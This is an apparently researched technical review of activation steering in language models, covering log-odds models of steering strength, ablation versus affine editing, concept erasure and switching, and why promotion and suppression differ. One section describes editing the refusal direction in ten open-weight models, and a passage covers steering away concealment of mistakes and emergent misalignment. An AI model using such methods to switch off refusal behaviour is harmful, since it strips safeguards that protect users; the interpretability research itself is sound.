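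The last step of a language model gives some reason to expect such a shift. It gives each possible next token a score that depends linearly on the activation, and the difference between two tokens' scores is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Adding αv just before this step therefore changes that log ratio by α times a fixed number, whatever the activation was. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer of this kind, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows. In a real model the vector usually enters at a middle layer, and later layers can distort or weaken its effect, so experiments are needed to show how constant the shift is.

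The idea also appeared in earlier theory. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives a lower bound for a behaviour score between −1 and 1. Apart from an error term, the bound is

tanh(shift + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the unsteered score. The function arctanh is half the log-odds once the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula therefore converts the default to log-odds, adds an amount that grows with the coefficient, and converts back.

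### The experiments behind the log-odds account

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed the idea into a model that makes testable predictions. They treat a language model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, meaning the belief before any evidence. In slightly adapted notation, the log-odds of an answer that matches the concept are

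b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the default, α is the steering coefficient, and a is the vector's effect per unit of α. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ sets how much they count, and k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. In this formula, the effect of steering is aα, which doesn't depend on the default or the number of examples.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and measured the probability of the "yes" or "no" that matched a persona. The five personas were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, plus moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples of persona-matching answers. For every combination of example count and coefficient, the researchers averaged the probability over 100 prompts. They then fitted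 the four constants with some neighbouring coefficients left out, and predicted the results for the omitted coefficients. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.97 or 0.98.

This design is useful here because the examples change the model's starting point while the vector stays the same. In the audit, each trait has its own vector and baseline. If empathy moves less than hyperbole, empathy may start higher or its vector may be weaker. Both explanations are consistent with the log-odds account, under which one vector has a constant effect across starting points but two vectors need not be equally strong.

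However, the correlation is high partly because, with many examples, the probabilities are close to 1 at every coefficient, and any sensible curve will match them there. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are also nearly equal, although their log-odds differ by more than 2. So the fit is strong evidence about the middle of the curve but weak evidence about the region near the top, where the audit's strongest defaults lie.

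Bigelow and colleagues also tested concepts that the model already favoured, including interest in science, interest in music and a desire to create allies. Steering still changed the model's answers, and the response had the same general shape as for the dark personas, though the correlation was lower, at 0.87. This counts against a general rule that steering can't affect default behaviour, but the test measured only the probability of a single word. A vector that makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to a statement about science may not make it show more curiosity in conversation.

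Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the account on longer answers from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Why Steering Works*. They wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one with the concept and one with its opposite, and measured the log-odds of the first over the second. The log-odds rose in a nearly straight line for small steering coefficients, then bent and flattened. Their formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters per curve, so a close fit is less impressive than it would be for a straight line. The straight stretch near zero agrees with the simpler model.

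Zeng and colleagues' scores are a judge's ratings of answers, not the percentage of answers that show the behaviour. If one nevertheless treats them as percentages, the log-odds account fits the broad pattern, but some results require vectors of different strengths. Hyperbole's gain of 42 points in Qwen3-8B requires a log-odds shift of at least 1.8, whatever its baseline. A trait that goes from 75 to less than 85 has shifted by less than 0.64. Any default trait that started near 75 and stayed there therefore had a much weaker vector than hyperbole, at least in the upward direction. That would be a real difference between the traits and would give Zeng and colleagues' reading some support.

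### Why a default can fall when pushed up

The straight line in log-odds holds only over a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues used very large coefficients, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt. In other words, the model was guessing. Xu and colleagues build this loss into their formula:

log-odds = (s + aα) × D(α) + c

Here s is the starting point, aα is the push from steering, and c is the level to which the log-odds return when steering has overwhelmed the model. D is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when steering moves the activation away from the region the model normally uses. Because D multiplies the starting point as well as the push, strong steering weakens whatever preference the model had before.

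In this example with invented numbers, c is zero, the push is +2 and D is 0.4. One behaviour starts with log-odds of +3 and the other with −3.

| | Default behaviour | Absent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 5% |
| Push without damage | 99% | 27% |
| Damage without a push | 77% | 23% |
| Push and damage together | 88% | 40% |

The combined effect raises the absent behaviour by 35 points and lowers the default one by 7, even though both were steered upwards. This resembles the audit's pattern, including its negative gains. The same thing may have happened to humour in gpt-oss-20b. One of the questions for that trait was "Tell me a joke", which an unsteered model presumably answers with a joke, so strong steering could only make the answer worse. The gain also averages over every layer tested, including layers where the vector may have done only harm.

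The third row is more troubling because damage unrelated to the trait raises the absent behaviour by 18 points and lowers the default by the same amount. In judged text, damage won't pull every score towards the middle, since garbled writing is neither warm nor sarcastic. But a damaged answer might well contain false statements, which a judge could score as hallucination, one of the traits with the largest gains. The standard check is to steer with random vectors of the same length. Zeng and colleagues say in their limitations that they did not run this check, so some unknown part of their gains may have nothing to do with the traits.

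*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a model towards answers based on the context in the prompt, and compared the results with those from a matched random vector. At one strength, steering helped on 11.7% of questions and hurt on 1.5%. The random vector helped on 1.5% and hurt on 2.9%, so almost all of the benefit depended on the steering vector's direction.

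Steering can easily disturb a default behaviour for reasons unrelated to the vector's label. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in 50 scenarios where it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Asking the user was the default and made up 78% of its tool calls. Yap tested vectors for five different traits, and in the best or most representative condition for each, the model asked less often. With the risk-taking vector, nothing replaced the questions, and the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 70%. Even the deference vector made the model ask less and act more, though Yap's definition of deference includes following instructions literally, which may mean doing the task without asking. Since all five vectors reduced asking, a reduction under any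 one of them is poor evidence that the vector represents that behaviour.

### A default on which questions?

The audit found empathy natural in both models on questions from people in distress. Sprejer and colleagues tested Llama models on academic questions, where empathy scored between 1.1 and 1.2 out of 5 without steering. Steering raised it a great deal. Humour was natural in gpt-oss-20b on questions that included a request for a joke, but scored 1.0 on the academic questions. The models and steering methods differ, so this isn't a direct test of the audit. Still, empathy's failure to rise in conversations that already contain a lot of it is weak evidence that it has no direction of its own.

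The agentic traits raise a further problem, because the audit measured them by what the model wrote. A typical question describes a stalled workflow and asks "How would you proceed?" A well-trained assistant will describe something resourceful and independent, and autonomy was natural in both models on this test. Yap measured autonomy by what the model did with its tools and found that it was low by default. On average, the unsteered model asked the user 1.04 times per scenario and used its other tools 0.30 times. With an autonomy vector at a coefficient of 2, it asked 0.12 times and used the other tools 2.10 times. Yap used a different model and built the vectors from a trained classifier instead of a difference between averages. Even so, assistants may describe agentic behaviour by default without acting that way when they do the work.

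### Separating a ceiling from a missing direction

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the model and the vector fixed and changing the baseline. For example, it could steer Qwen3-8B with the empathy vector on prompts from distressed users, where the model is already empathetic, and on prompts from exams, where it probably isn't. It would use coefficients from −2.5 to 2.5 and repeat the procedure with random vectors of the same length.

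The researchers should not rely only on the judge's score. For each prompt, they could also write a warm answer and a cold one, as Xu and colleagues did for their concepts, and record the model's log-odds between the two. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a move from 95% to 99.3% counts for as much as a move from 5% to 28%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the difference between the model's scores for two answers, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. That count matters for defaults because large effects in opposite directions could average to zero.

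There are then three possibilities. The vector may represent a direction that continues past the model's default level of empathy, but the scale doesn't show the further increase. It may represent only the difference between a cold answer and the model's usual one, so it adds nothing when the model already answers that way. Or it may have no particular connection with empathy.

| Test, compared with random vectors | Direction hidden by a ceiling | Step that ends at the default | No distinct direction |
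|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it, distressed users, judge's score | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Adding it, distressed users, log-odds | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Subtracting it, distressed users, either measure | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Adding it, exam questions, either measure | Rise | Rise | Little change |

The audit's main results come from the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The second row distinguishes a ceiling from a step that ends at the default, and the other two rows show whether the vector has no distinct effect on empathy. The coefficients would have to stay in the range where answers remain coherent, because damage to the answers could turn a rise in the second row into a fall.

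## Is subtracting a vector the same as removing the behaviour?

Subtracting a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so the result depends on where the activation started. Removing a behaviour would require bringing every activation to a level that counts as "none" of that behaviour. Subtraction reaches that level only by coincidence, and a researcher who wants to reach it deliberately has to decide which level counts as "none".

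### Four operations on one direction

Let proj(h) be the part of an activation h that lies along the steering vector v. The rest of h is at right angles to v, and none of these four operations changes it.

| Operation | Formula | New position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h′ = h + αv | Higher by a fixed distance |
| Subtracting | h′ = h − αv | Lower by a fixed distance |
| Ablation | h′ = h − proj(h) | Zero |
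| Affine editing | h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(m⁻) + αv | A chosen level, counted from the negative average m⁻ |

The first two shift the activation, and the last two set its position. The next table shows all four applied to the formality example. The casual average is 2, the formal average is 10, and only model A is formal by default.

| Operation | Model A (starts at 9) | Model B (starts at 3) |
|---|---|---|
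| Add v once | 17 | 11 |
| Subtract v once | 1 | −5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

Subtraction could also bring both models to 2, but it would need a coefficient of 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B. In a real model the position varies from token to token as well, so no single coefficient would work.

Only the affine edit produces levels that the examples represent. Adding, subtracting and ablation all give results outside the range from 2 to 10. Individual examples vary around their averages, so some may well lie at 0, 1 or 11. But 17 and −5 are each 7 units beyond the nearest average, which is almost as far as the two averages are from each other. The model's later layers learned to process activations that occur in ordinary use. Beyond those, the behaviour may keep growing, level off or reverse, or the output may become nonsense.

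Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, observed some of this in Llama 2 7B Chat. They varied the coefficient and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed a trait. When they subtracted the vector for a trait labelled "power", the preference stopped falling at a coefficient of about −0.6. When they added it, the preference peaked at about 0.5 and then declined, so adding the whole vector had less effect than adding half of it. To correct for this, they find the interval over which the preference rises steadily for each vector and relabel its ends as −1 and 1.

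The path from casual to formal may also be curved. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fits a curved path to each concept in image-generation models. Unlike on a straight path, the vector needed to take the same step along a curve depends on the starting point. If a language model represents formality on a curve, extending the vector from 2 to 10 beyond 10 may not lead to anything more formal.

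### Why zero need not mean "none"

Ablation sets the position to zero, which is an arbitrary point on the scale. If the activations had a different common offset and the rest of the model were adapted to it, the vector would still be 8, because the offset cancels. Adding or subtracting the vector would have the same effect as before, but ablation would have a different effect.

| Change in offset | Casual average | Formal average | Models A and B | Where ablation puts both models |
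|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 9 and 3 | Slightly below the casual average |
| +100 | 102 | 110 | 109 and 103 | 102 below the casual average |
| −6 | −4 | 4 | 3 and −3 | Halfway between the averages |
| −10 | −8 | 0 | −1 and −7 | At the formal average |

In the last row, a researcher who ablated the formality direction to get rid of formality would make both models more formal.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, which proposed affine editing in November 2024, gives two reasons to doubt that zero represents the absence of a behaviour. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviours are typically present to some degree in a network. The second reason also counts against using the model's ordinary activation to represent absence.

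Some methods still use zero as their baseline. When *IDEEA* (2026) picks a steering direction for each input, it treats the origin of activation space as "no meaning". It steers the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, but the text can still be thoroughly formal for other reasons.

### Deriving the affine edit

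Affine editing replaces zero with a reference point r. Any activation equals r plus its displacement from r, and the displacement splits into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, written here as perp:

h = r + perp(h − r) + βv

The number β is the amount of the behaviour, counted from r. To remove the behaviour relative to r, set β to zero. Since perp(h − r) is h − r without its part along v, what remains is

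h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r)

Adding αv then sets the amount to α:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r) + αv

Ablation is the case where r and α are both zero. The paper requires that α = 0 give the average position of the examples without the behaviour, so r is that average, m⁻. It also requires that α = 1 give the average position of the examples with the behaviour, m⁺, so v must be the difference between the two averages, m⁺ − m⁻. These values give the formula in the first table.

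Setting the coefficient α to 0 leaves the model unchanged under plain addition, but under the affine edit it holds the behaviour at the level of the negative examples. This removes the behaviour only if those examples merely lack it. If they show its opposite, as casual text does for formality, α = 0 produces the opposite.

### Does the reference point matter in practice?

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* tested the affine edit on refusal in ten open-weight models, using harmful and harmless requests. Refusal is a suitable test because, by default, the same model often refuses harmful requests and rarely refuses harmless ones. With plain addition, the same coefficient gave different refusal rates for the two kinds of request. The affine edit made the rates more alike, even in models where no method fully controlled refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates were close only for values of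 α slightly outside the range 0 to 1, so the two averages were useful but inexact markers of "absent" and "present".

The most telling result comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one token to the next instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens as a transformer does. Ablation made it write strings of digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit at α = 0 gave coherent text. Both operations fix the position along v, so they discard the same information about the input and differ only by the constant proj(m⁻). The damage must therefore have come from where ablation left the activations, rather than from the lost information. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was far too strong an intervention in this model but not in Llama 2. A researcher who saw only the ablated output might have concluded that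 the model couldn't write without this direction. However, the paper covers only one behaviour, and the published example is a single reply.

Setting the level doesn't always work better than adding a vector. Ogasawara and colleagues use the same kind of edit, on a scale where −1 is the negative average and 1 is the positive average. In their tests, it steered about as well as addition. We would expect this if the test questions all start from similar positions, because adding the same vector then moves them all to roughly the same place.

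The difference is clearer in longer answers. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to conceal a mistake or to dismiss a user's distress. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion in three ways. The first method added a fixed vector to every token. The other two changed a token only if it fell below a boundary between the good and bad examples. The second method moved such a token to a target level among the good examples, and the third reflected it across the boundary. In the formality example, with a boundary at 6 and a target of 10, the second method would move model B to 10 and leave model A at 9.

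All three methods restored the traits to a similar degree. On Llama, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100. But even at its best setting, the fixed push lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability, while the selective methods mostly preserved them. The exception was the targeted method when it steered Llama towards honesty. Its boundary was drawn between honest and dishonest answers, but honesty wasn't at issue in the ordinary test prompts. Tokens from those prompts lay near or below the boundary, so the method moved them as though they were dishonest. Reflection did less harm because it barely moves a token that lies just below the boundary.

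### Erasing a concept and switching it for another

Researchers who study concept erasure use "remove" in another sense, to mean changing the activations so that you can't tell from them which examples had the concept. LEACE, a standard method, applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift). Of all the affine maps that leave no correlation between the activations and the concept's label, it uses the one that changes the activations least.

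Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that ablation is the same as LEACE if the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions without correlation. The first condition is the reference-point argument again. When the average isn't zero, LEACE includes a constant that keeps the average unchanged, so it in effect measures from the average of all the data. If half the texts in the formality example are formal and half are casual, that average is 6, and erasing formality moves both models to 6. Formal and casual texts can't be told apart there, but 6 is still halfway between casual and formal. Ablation, the affine edit and LEACE would therefore put the models at 0, 2 and 6 respectively, and each could be described as removing formality.

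The affine-editing paper also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments. LEACE did not make refusal depend less on the prompt, and in many cases it made the dependence worse. This is less surprising given that LEACE is designed to hide a label with the least possible change rather than to hold a behaviour at a known level.

Removing twice as much as ablation does gives a reflection:

h′ = h − 2proj(h)

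Each position changes sign. Gaintseva and colleagues show that, under the same two conditions, this is the smallest affine change that reverses the correlation with the label. Their general version, LEACE-Switch, reflects activations through the overall average. With the average at 6, model A moves from 9 to 3 and model B from 3 to 9. An operation meant to make formal writing casual would therefore also make the casual model write formally.

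MidSteer is their attempt at a one-way switch. It uses separate labels for a source concept, such as horses, and a target concept, such as motorcycles. Let s be the correlation pattern between the activations and the source label (strictly, their covariance), and t the same for the target. In the simplest case, where activations vary equally in all directions without correlation, the edit is

h′ = h + a(t − s)

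where a is the amount of s in the activation, counted from the overall average. The edit takes out that amount of s and puts in the same amount of t. An activation with a = 0 stays where it is, so text that is already about motorcycles can remain so.

This requires the source concept to be linearly detectable at that layer, and the data to include texts that express neither concept. If every text were either formal or casual, t would equal −s and the formula would reduce to the two-way reflection. MidSteer therefore cannot switch a trait to its complement without also switching the complement to the trait, and this is the case that matters most for a default behaviour.

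Gaintseva and colleagues tested switching the topic from horses to motorcycles in Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4o-mini scored the text from 0 to 10 for each topic. The table gives their results at a strength of 3. In theory, the switch is complete at a strength of 2 for the two reflections and at a strength of 1 for MidSteer.

| Method | Prompts about horses: horse / motorcycle | Prompts about motorcycles: horse / motorcycle |
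|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.7 |
| Reflection through zero | 1.4 / 7.8 | 4.9 / 4.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 1.9 / 7.5 | 5.3 / 3.4 |
| MidSteer | 0.1 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 9.8 |

As the algebra predicts, the reflections also pushed motorcycle texts towards horses, and MidSteer didn't. The algebra predicted the steering strength less well. At MidSteer's theoretical setting of 1, the model still wrote about horses, with a horse score of 9.7. At 5, motorcycles had begun to appear in texts about cows.

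The results for behaviour are weaker. When the researchers used MidSteer to try to switch toxicity to helpfulness in the same model, a steering strength of 5 cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, but helpfulness stayed at 0.117, so the method reduced toxicity without measurably replacing it with helpfulness. In Qwen2.5-14B, toxicity fell only from 0.265 to 0.256.

### What adding and ablation can each establish

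If adding a steering vector produces a behaviour that was absent, the vector's direction is sufficient to produce it, at least at that strength and on those prompts. If ablating the direction stops a behaviour, that behaviour depends on the direction, but neither result implies the other.

Suppose a model answers in French if the user writes in French or the system prompt asks for French, and it represents these two cues along separate directions. Adding either direction to an English conversation would make the model answer in French, but ablating one would change nothing when the other was active.

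In the opposite case, a behaviour depends on a direction that isn't sufficient to produce it. For example, a model uses the formal French pronoun "vous" to address one person only when it is writing both in French and formally. Ablating a formality direction might stop the model from using "vous", but adding that direction while it answers in English won't produce the pronoun.

The horse experiment gives a real example of the first kind. Gaintseva and colleagues tested both plain ablation and reflection with the direction that separates horses from motorcycles, using the same prompts and the same places in the model. Ablation left the horse score at 9.7. The full reflection, at a strength of 2, cut it to 2.2 and raised the motorcycle score from 0.1 to 7.6. The direction was therefore sufficient to change the subject even though the subject didn't depend on it. A likely reason is that they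 edited only the outputs of the attention layers. The residual stream still carried the word "horse" from the prompt, and ablation removed one source of information about horses without adding any about motorcycles. In the refusal experiments, the edit applied to the entire residual stream at one layer, so information couldn't bypass it.

Their separate tests of erasure gave similar results. At the strength that should erase a concept completely, neither ablation nor LEACE lowered the scores for horses or dogs by more than 0.2 points in any of three language models. Higher strengths did lower them. With LEACE at a strength of 3, the horse score in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.7 to 0.6, while texts on other topics still scored above 8 for their own subjects. In Llama 2 the horse score fell from 8.6 to 0.2, but texts about cows also fell from 8.4 to 3.3 and texts about dogs from 8.7 to 4.0, so the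 low horse score is mostly a sign of general damage. Even the Qwen result doesn't show that the model depends on the direction to write about horses, because a strength of 3 moves an activation past the average to twice its original distance on the other side. It therefore tests whether the reversed direction can suppress horses.

Likewise, if ordinary subtraction of v stops a behaviour, the reversed vector is sufficient to suppress it, but the behaviour need not have depended on v. Subtraction may have introduced something that competes with the behaviour, as subtracting "love minus hate" introduces hate. Ablation can also mislead when zero lies far from the model's usual activations, as it did in the recurrent network. A fairer test of dependence is to hold the position along v at several levels within the range of the examples and check that the text stays coherent. If the behaviour is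 equally strong at every level, it doesn't depend on the position along v within that range. The size of the two effects is a separate question (see *Are promotion and suppression mirror images in practice?*).

Which of these tests is possible depends on the model's default behaviour. Adding v can show sufficiency only on prompts where the behaviour is absent, and ablating v can show dependence only on prompts where it is present. For formality, we can test sufficiency by adding v to model B and dependence by fixing the level in model A. Running both tests in a single model requires two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that doesn't.

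Herbster and colleagues describe a case with both kinds of evidence in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated tasks. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding one direction could induce this misbehaviour and ablating the same direction could remove it. Together, the two results support a stronger claim about the direction than either would alone, although other directions might pass the same tests.

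## Are promotion and suppression mirror images in practice?

Adding and subtracting a steering vector move an activation the same distance in opposite directions, but the effects on the model's output are seldom equal and opposite. Stopping a model from giving one answer is usually easier than making it give a particular different answer. Yet when researchers measure accuracy on a test, promotion tends to improve it more than suppression does. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the experiments change different things and define success differently.

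### Where a mirror image is likely

Promotion and suppression should mirror each other most closely when only two outputs are possible. If a question can only be answered "yes" or "no", raising the log-odds of "yes" by 2 lowers the log-odds of "no" by 2, so promoting one answer is the same as suppressing the other. Promoting and suppressing the same answer can still change its probability by different numbers of percentage points, because an answer that is already rare has little room to fall.

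This fits the tests by Panickssery and colleagues and by Ogasawara and colleagues, in which the same vector could shift the model's choice of answer in either direction.

Free text is different because there are many more ways to lack a behaviour than to show it. A model that stops telling jokes might write a plain answer, a refusal, a sad story or a string of broken words, and a judge rating humour would score all four low. To score well on promotion, the model has to write something humorous, and most disturbances won't make it do that.

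### Removing an answer and installing another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured both outcomes in the same experiment. An attribution graph is a map of the internal features that contributed to a model's answer. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks down the computation inside the layers. Birardi and Paulo grouped the features under names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", then tested whether the names were accurate.

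Gemma-2-2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To get "Sacramento" instead, researchers weakened the features associated with Dallas, Texas and Austin and strengthened those associated with Oakland, California and Sacramento. They made similar swaps for prompts about who wrote a book, who founded a company and what a painter's first name was. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of features from each layer, chosen at random from outside the named groups.

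They recorded how often the original answer disappeared and how often the intended one appeared. The table gives the results at the standard strengths.

| Subject | Swaps | Named features: original gone / target appears | Random features: original gone / target appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 92.8% / 31.4% | 83.4% / 4.6% |
| Books | 90 | 64.4% / 6.7% | 88.1% / 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 64.4% / 23.5% | 87.4% / 0.5% |
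| Paintings | 90 | 37.8% / 4.4% | 74.4% / 0.0% |

Random features removed the answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the named features in three of the four subjects, but they almost never produced the target. If a researcher had only counted how often "Austin" disappeared, the random features would have looked like good representations of Texas.

Birardi and Paulo explain the gap by saying that suppression requires coverage and targeting requires specificity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's scores for the next word are 6 for "Austin", 5 for "Dallas", 4 for "Texas" and 0 for "Sacramento". "Austin" loses its lead if its score falls by slightly more than 1 relative to "Dallas", which a random disturbance can easily cause. To take the lead, "Sacramento" has to gain more than 6 on "Austin" and overtake every other word.

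However, the experiment didn't test suppression by itself. Every run also strengthened a second set of features, using a factor of 20, compared with −2 for the features it weakened. The random runs may have lost the original answer because of the features they strengthened. The factor of −2 also reverses the sign of a feature's contribution instead of just removing it, because the edit adds −2 times the contribution to an activation that already contains it once. This is the reflection from the previous section, applied to many features at once.

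The strength of 20 was also a poor choice for promotion. When the researchers searched for a better strength and the best combination of feature groups, the target appeared in 72.8% of swaps between states and 77.8% of swaps between books. Successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Below that range the original answer often remained, and above it the text could break down. Promotion therefore works better than the table suggests, but even with the search, random features reached the target in at most 7.6% of cases in any subject.

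Choosing features by their influence did not work well either. In one test, the researchers tried to change the answer for 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 using their named features, but for at most 6 when they instead strengthened the features with the most influence on the "Austin" answer, without using the names.

Promotion also depended on the model's default. Most states worked as the starting point of a swap, but Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as the target. Birardi and Paulo think this is because the model already gives their capitals a low probability, and often fails to name them even when asked directly. Among the paintings, one version of the intervention succeeded on only one of 90 swaps, and in that swap the target name was already the model's third choice. Promotion may therefore fail because the answer started with too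 low a probability, even if the features represent it.

The same caution applies to subtracting a contrastive vector, since a random vector also sharply reduced information leaks in the "automated grading" thread. A fall in a behaviour is informative only if random vectors cause a smaller fall, and it is more informative if the researcher also reports what the model did instead.

### What rises when a direction goes down

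Subtracting a concept's direction can also introduce content. A model gives each word a score, called a logit, based on how far its final activation points along that word's direction. A concept's direction points partly towards some words and partly away from others, so subtracting it lowers the logits of the first group and raises those of the second.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained to make its predictions through a layer of named concepts. Each concept has a direction that the model uses, so nobody has to estimate it from examples. Even so, subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

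Their remedy is a gate applied to the logits, which works as follows.

1. Take the concept's direction and scale it to length 1. Call it e.
2. For every word w in the vocabulary, compute the alignment a(w) between e and the word's direction. This is the amount by which one unit of the concept raises that word's logit.
3. Replace every negative alignment with zero and leave the positive ones as they are. This function is called a ReLU, for rectified linear unit.
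4. Multiply the result by a strength s and subtract it from the word's logit.

In symbols, plain subtraction is

new logit(w) = logit(w) − s·a(w)

and gated subtraction is

new logit(w) = logit(w) − s·max(0, a(w))

The next table uses invented numbers for a vocabulary of four words, with s = 2.

| Word | Alignment | Logit before | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | +3 | 4 (56%) | −2 (0.1%) | −2 (0.6%) |
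| editor | +2 | 3 (21%) | −1 (0.2%) | −1 (1.6%) |
| the | 0 | 3 (21%) | 3 (12%) | 3 (86%) |
| problem | −2 | 1 (3%) | 5 (88%) | 1 (12%) |

Plain subtraction removes the publishing words but makes "problem" the most likely word. The gate doesn't change the logit of "problem". The probability of "problem" still rises from 3% to 12%, because the probability taken from "journal" and "editor" is redistributed among the other words, but the ratio between the probabilities of "problem" and "the" doesn't change.

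Adding the concept has the opposite side effect of lowering the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints". Readers are unlikely to notice, because a text about publishing would rarely have included those words anyway. The changes to the logits are exact mirror images, but the side effect is visible mainly when the researcher subtracts the concept.

The gate applies only to the last step. To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues also subtract its direction from the activations in a range of earlier layers, without a gate. They scale their injections so that the largest rise the concept can cause in any word's logit equals a fixed target. If a concept's strongest negative alignment with a word is larger than its strongest positive one, subtracting the same amount will raise an unrelated word's logit by more than that target.

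A gate on words also acts regardless of why the model is using a word. If the gate suppresses "journal", the model might still write about publishing in other terms, or it might be unable to mention somebody's private diary.

Subtracting a contrastive vector makes different words more likely depending on whether the negative examples show the opposite of the trait or merely lack it. If they merely lack it, those words may have no common theme, as with the reverse of the human-grader direction in the same forum thread. A vector can therefore have a clear meaning when added but not when subtracted.

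### Promoting useful units and suppressing the rest

Some evidence appears to show that promotion is more effective than suppression. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a steering vector changes too much at once, and that it's better to change a few well-chosen numbers within an activation. They use the term "atomic unit" for the part of the model that each number controls.

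To choose the units, they ran the model on up to 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers and counted how often each number was higher for the right answer. A unit that was higher in 90% of pairs, or lower in 90%, is a good candidate. They then changed at most 100 of the best candidates in proportion to their current values:

new x = x + γx

γ is positive if the unit's activation was usually higher for right answers and negative if it was usually lower. The more consistent the difference, the larger γ is in magnitude. Suppression, the opposite strategy, reduced the activations of the units that did least to separate right from wrong answers.

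They compared the strategies in Llama 2 7B Chat on three tests. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions. In COPA, it picks the more plausible of two causes or effects, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The promotion method has one version for the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, and another for the attention heads.

| Test | Questions | Unsteered | Suppression | Promotion, feed-forward | Promotion, attention |
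|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| COPA | 500 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 82.8% | 75.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 50.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 52.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that promotion consistently outperforms suppression. Their strongest evidence is from COPA, where promotion in the feed-forward networks added 60 correct answers and suppression added only 4. On WinoGrande, the same two methods differ by about two questions, and promotion in the attention heads did slightly worse than suppression. The suppression figures are the best from a search over many settings, so the gain of 4 on COPA could easily be luck.

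The promotion and suppression interventions compared here are not mirror images, because they act on different units, in different numbers and with very different force. Promotion changes at most 100 of the most informative units. Suppression acts on the least informative units, and the search included settings that covered up to 99.95% of all units. Suppression multiplied these units by factors between 0.05 and 0.99, so it could never reverse their signs.

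The promotion method is much more forceful. For these three tests, the reported overall strengths are 10 or more in every model and a chosen unit's consistency is at least about one half, so γ is at least 5 in size. A unit that goes up therefore becomes at least six times as large. A unit that goes down changes sign and becomes at least four times as large as before, rather than shrinking towards zero. The "promotion" strategy thus includes a drastic kind of suppression of units that were usually lower for right answers.

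The result is better described as showing that changing the informative units helps more than turning down the uninformative ones. This is unsurprising, and it provides little evidence about whether a single direction works better for promotion than for suppression. The number of units also matters a great deal. Applying the promotion method to 200 units instead of fewer than 100 lowered accuracy on COPA from 82.8% to 77.2%, and applying it to 1,000 units eliminated the gain.

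Feng and colleagues explain this by citing 2022 work on feed-forward networks, which found that these networks build a prediction mostly by promoting the leading candidates and rarely by suppressing the alternatives. If so, strengthening a promoter works with the model's usual process. This plausibly explains why feed-forward promotion did so well on COPA, but the comparison with suppression doesn't test that explanation.

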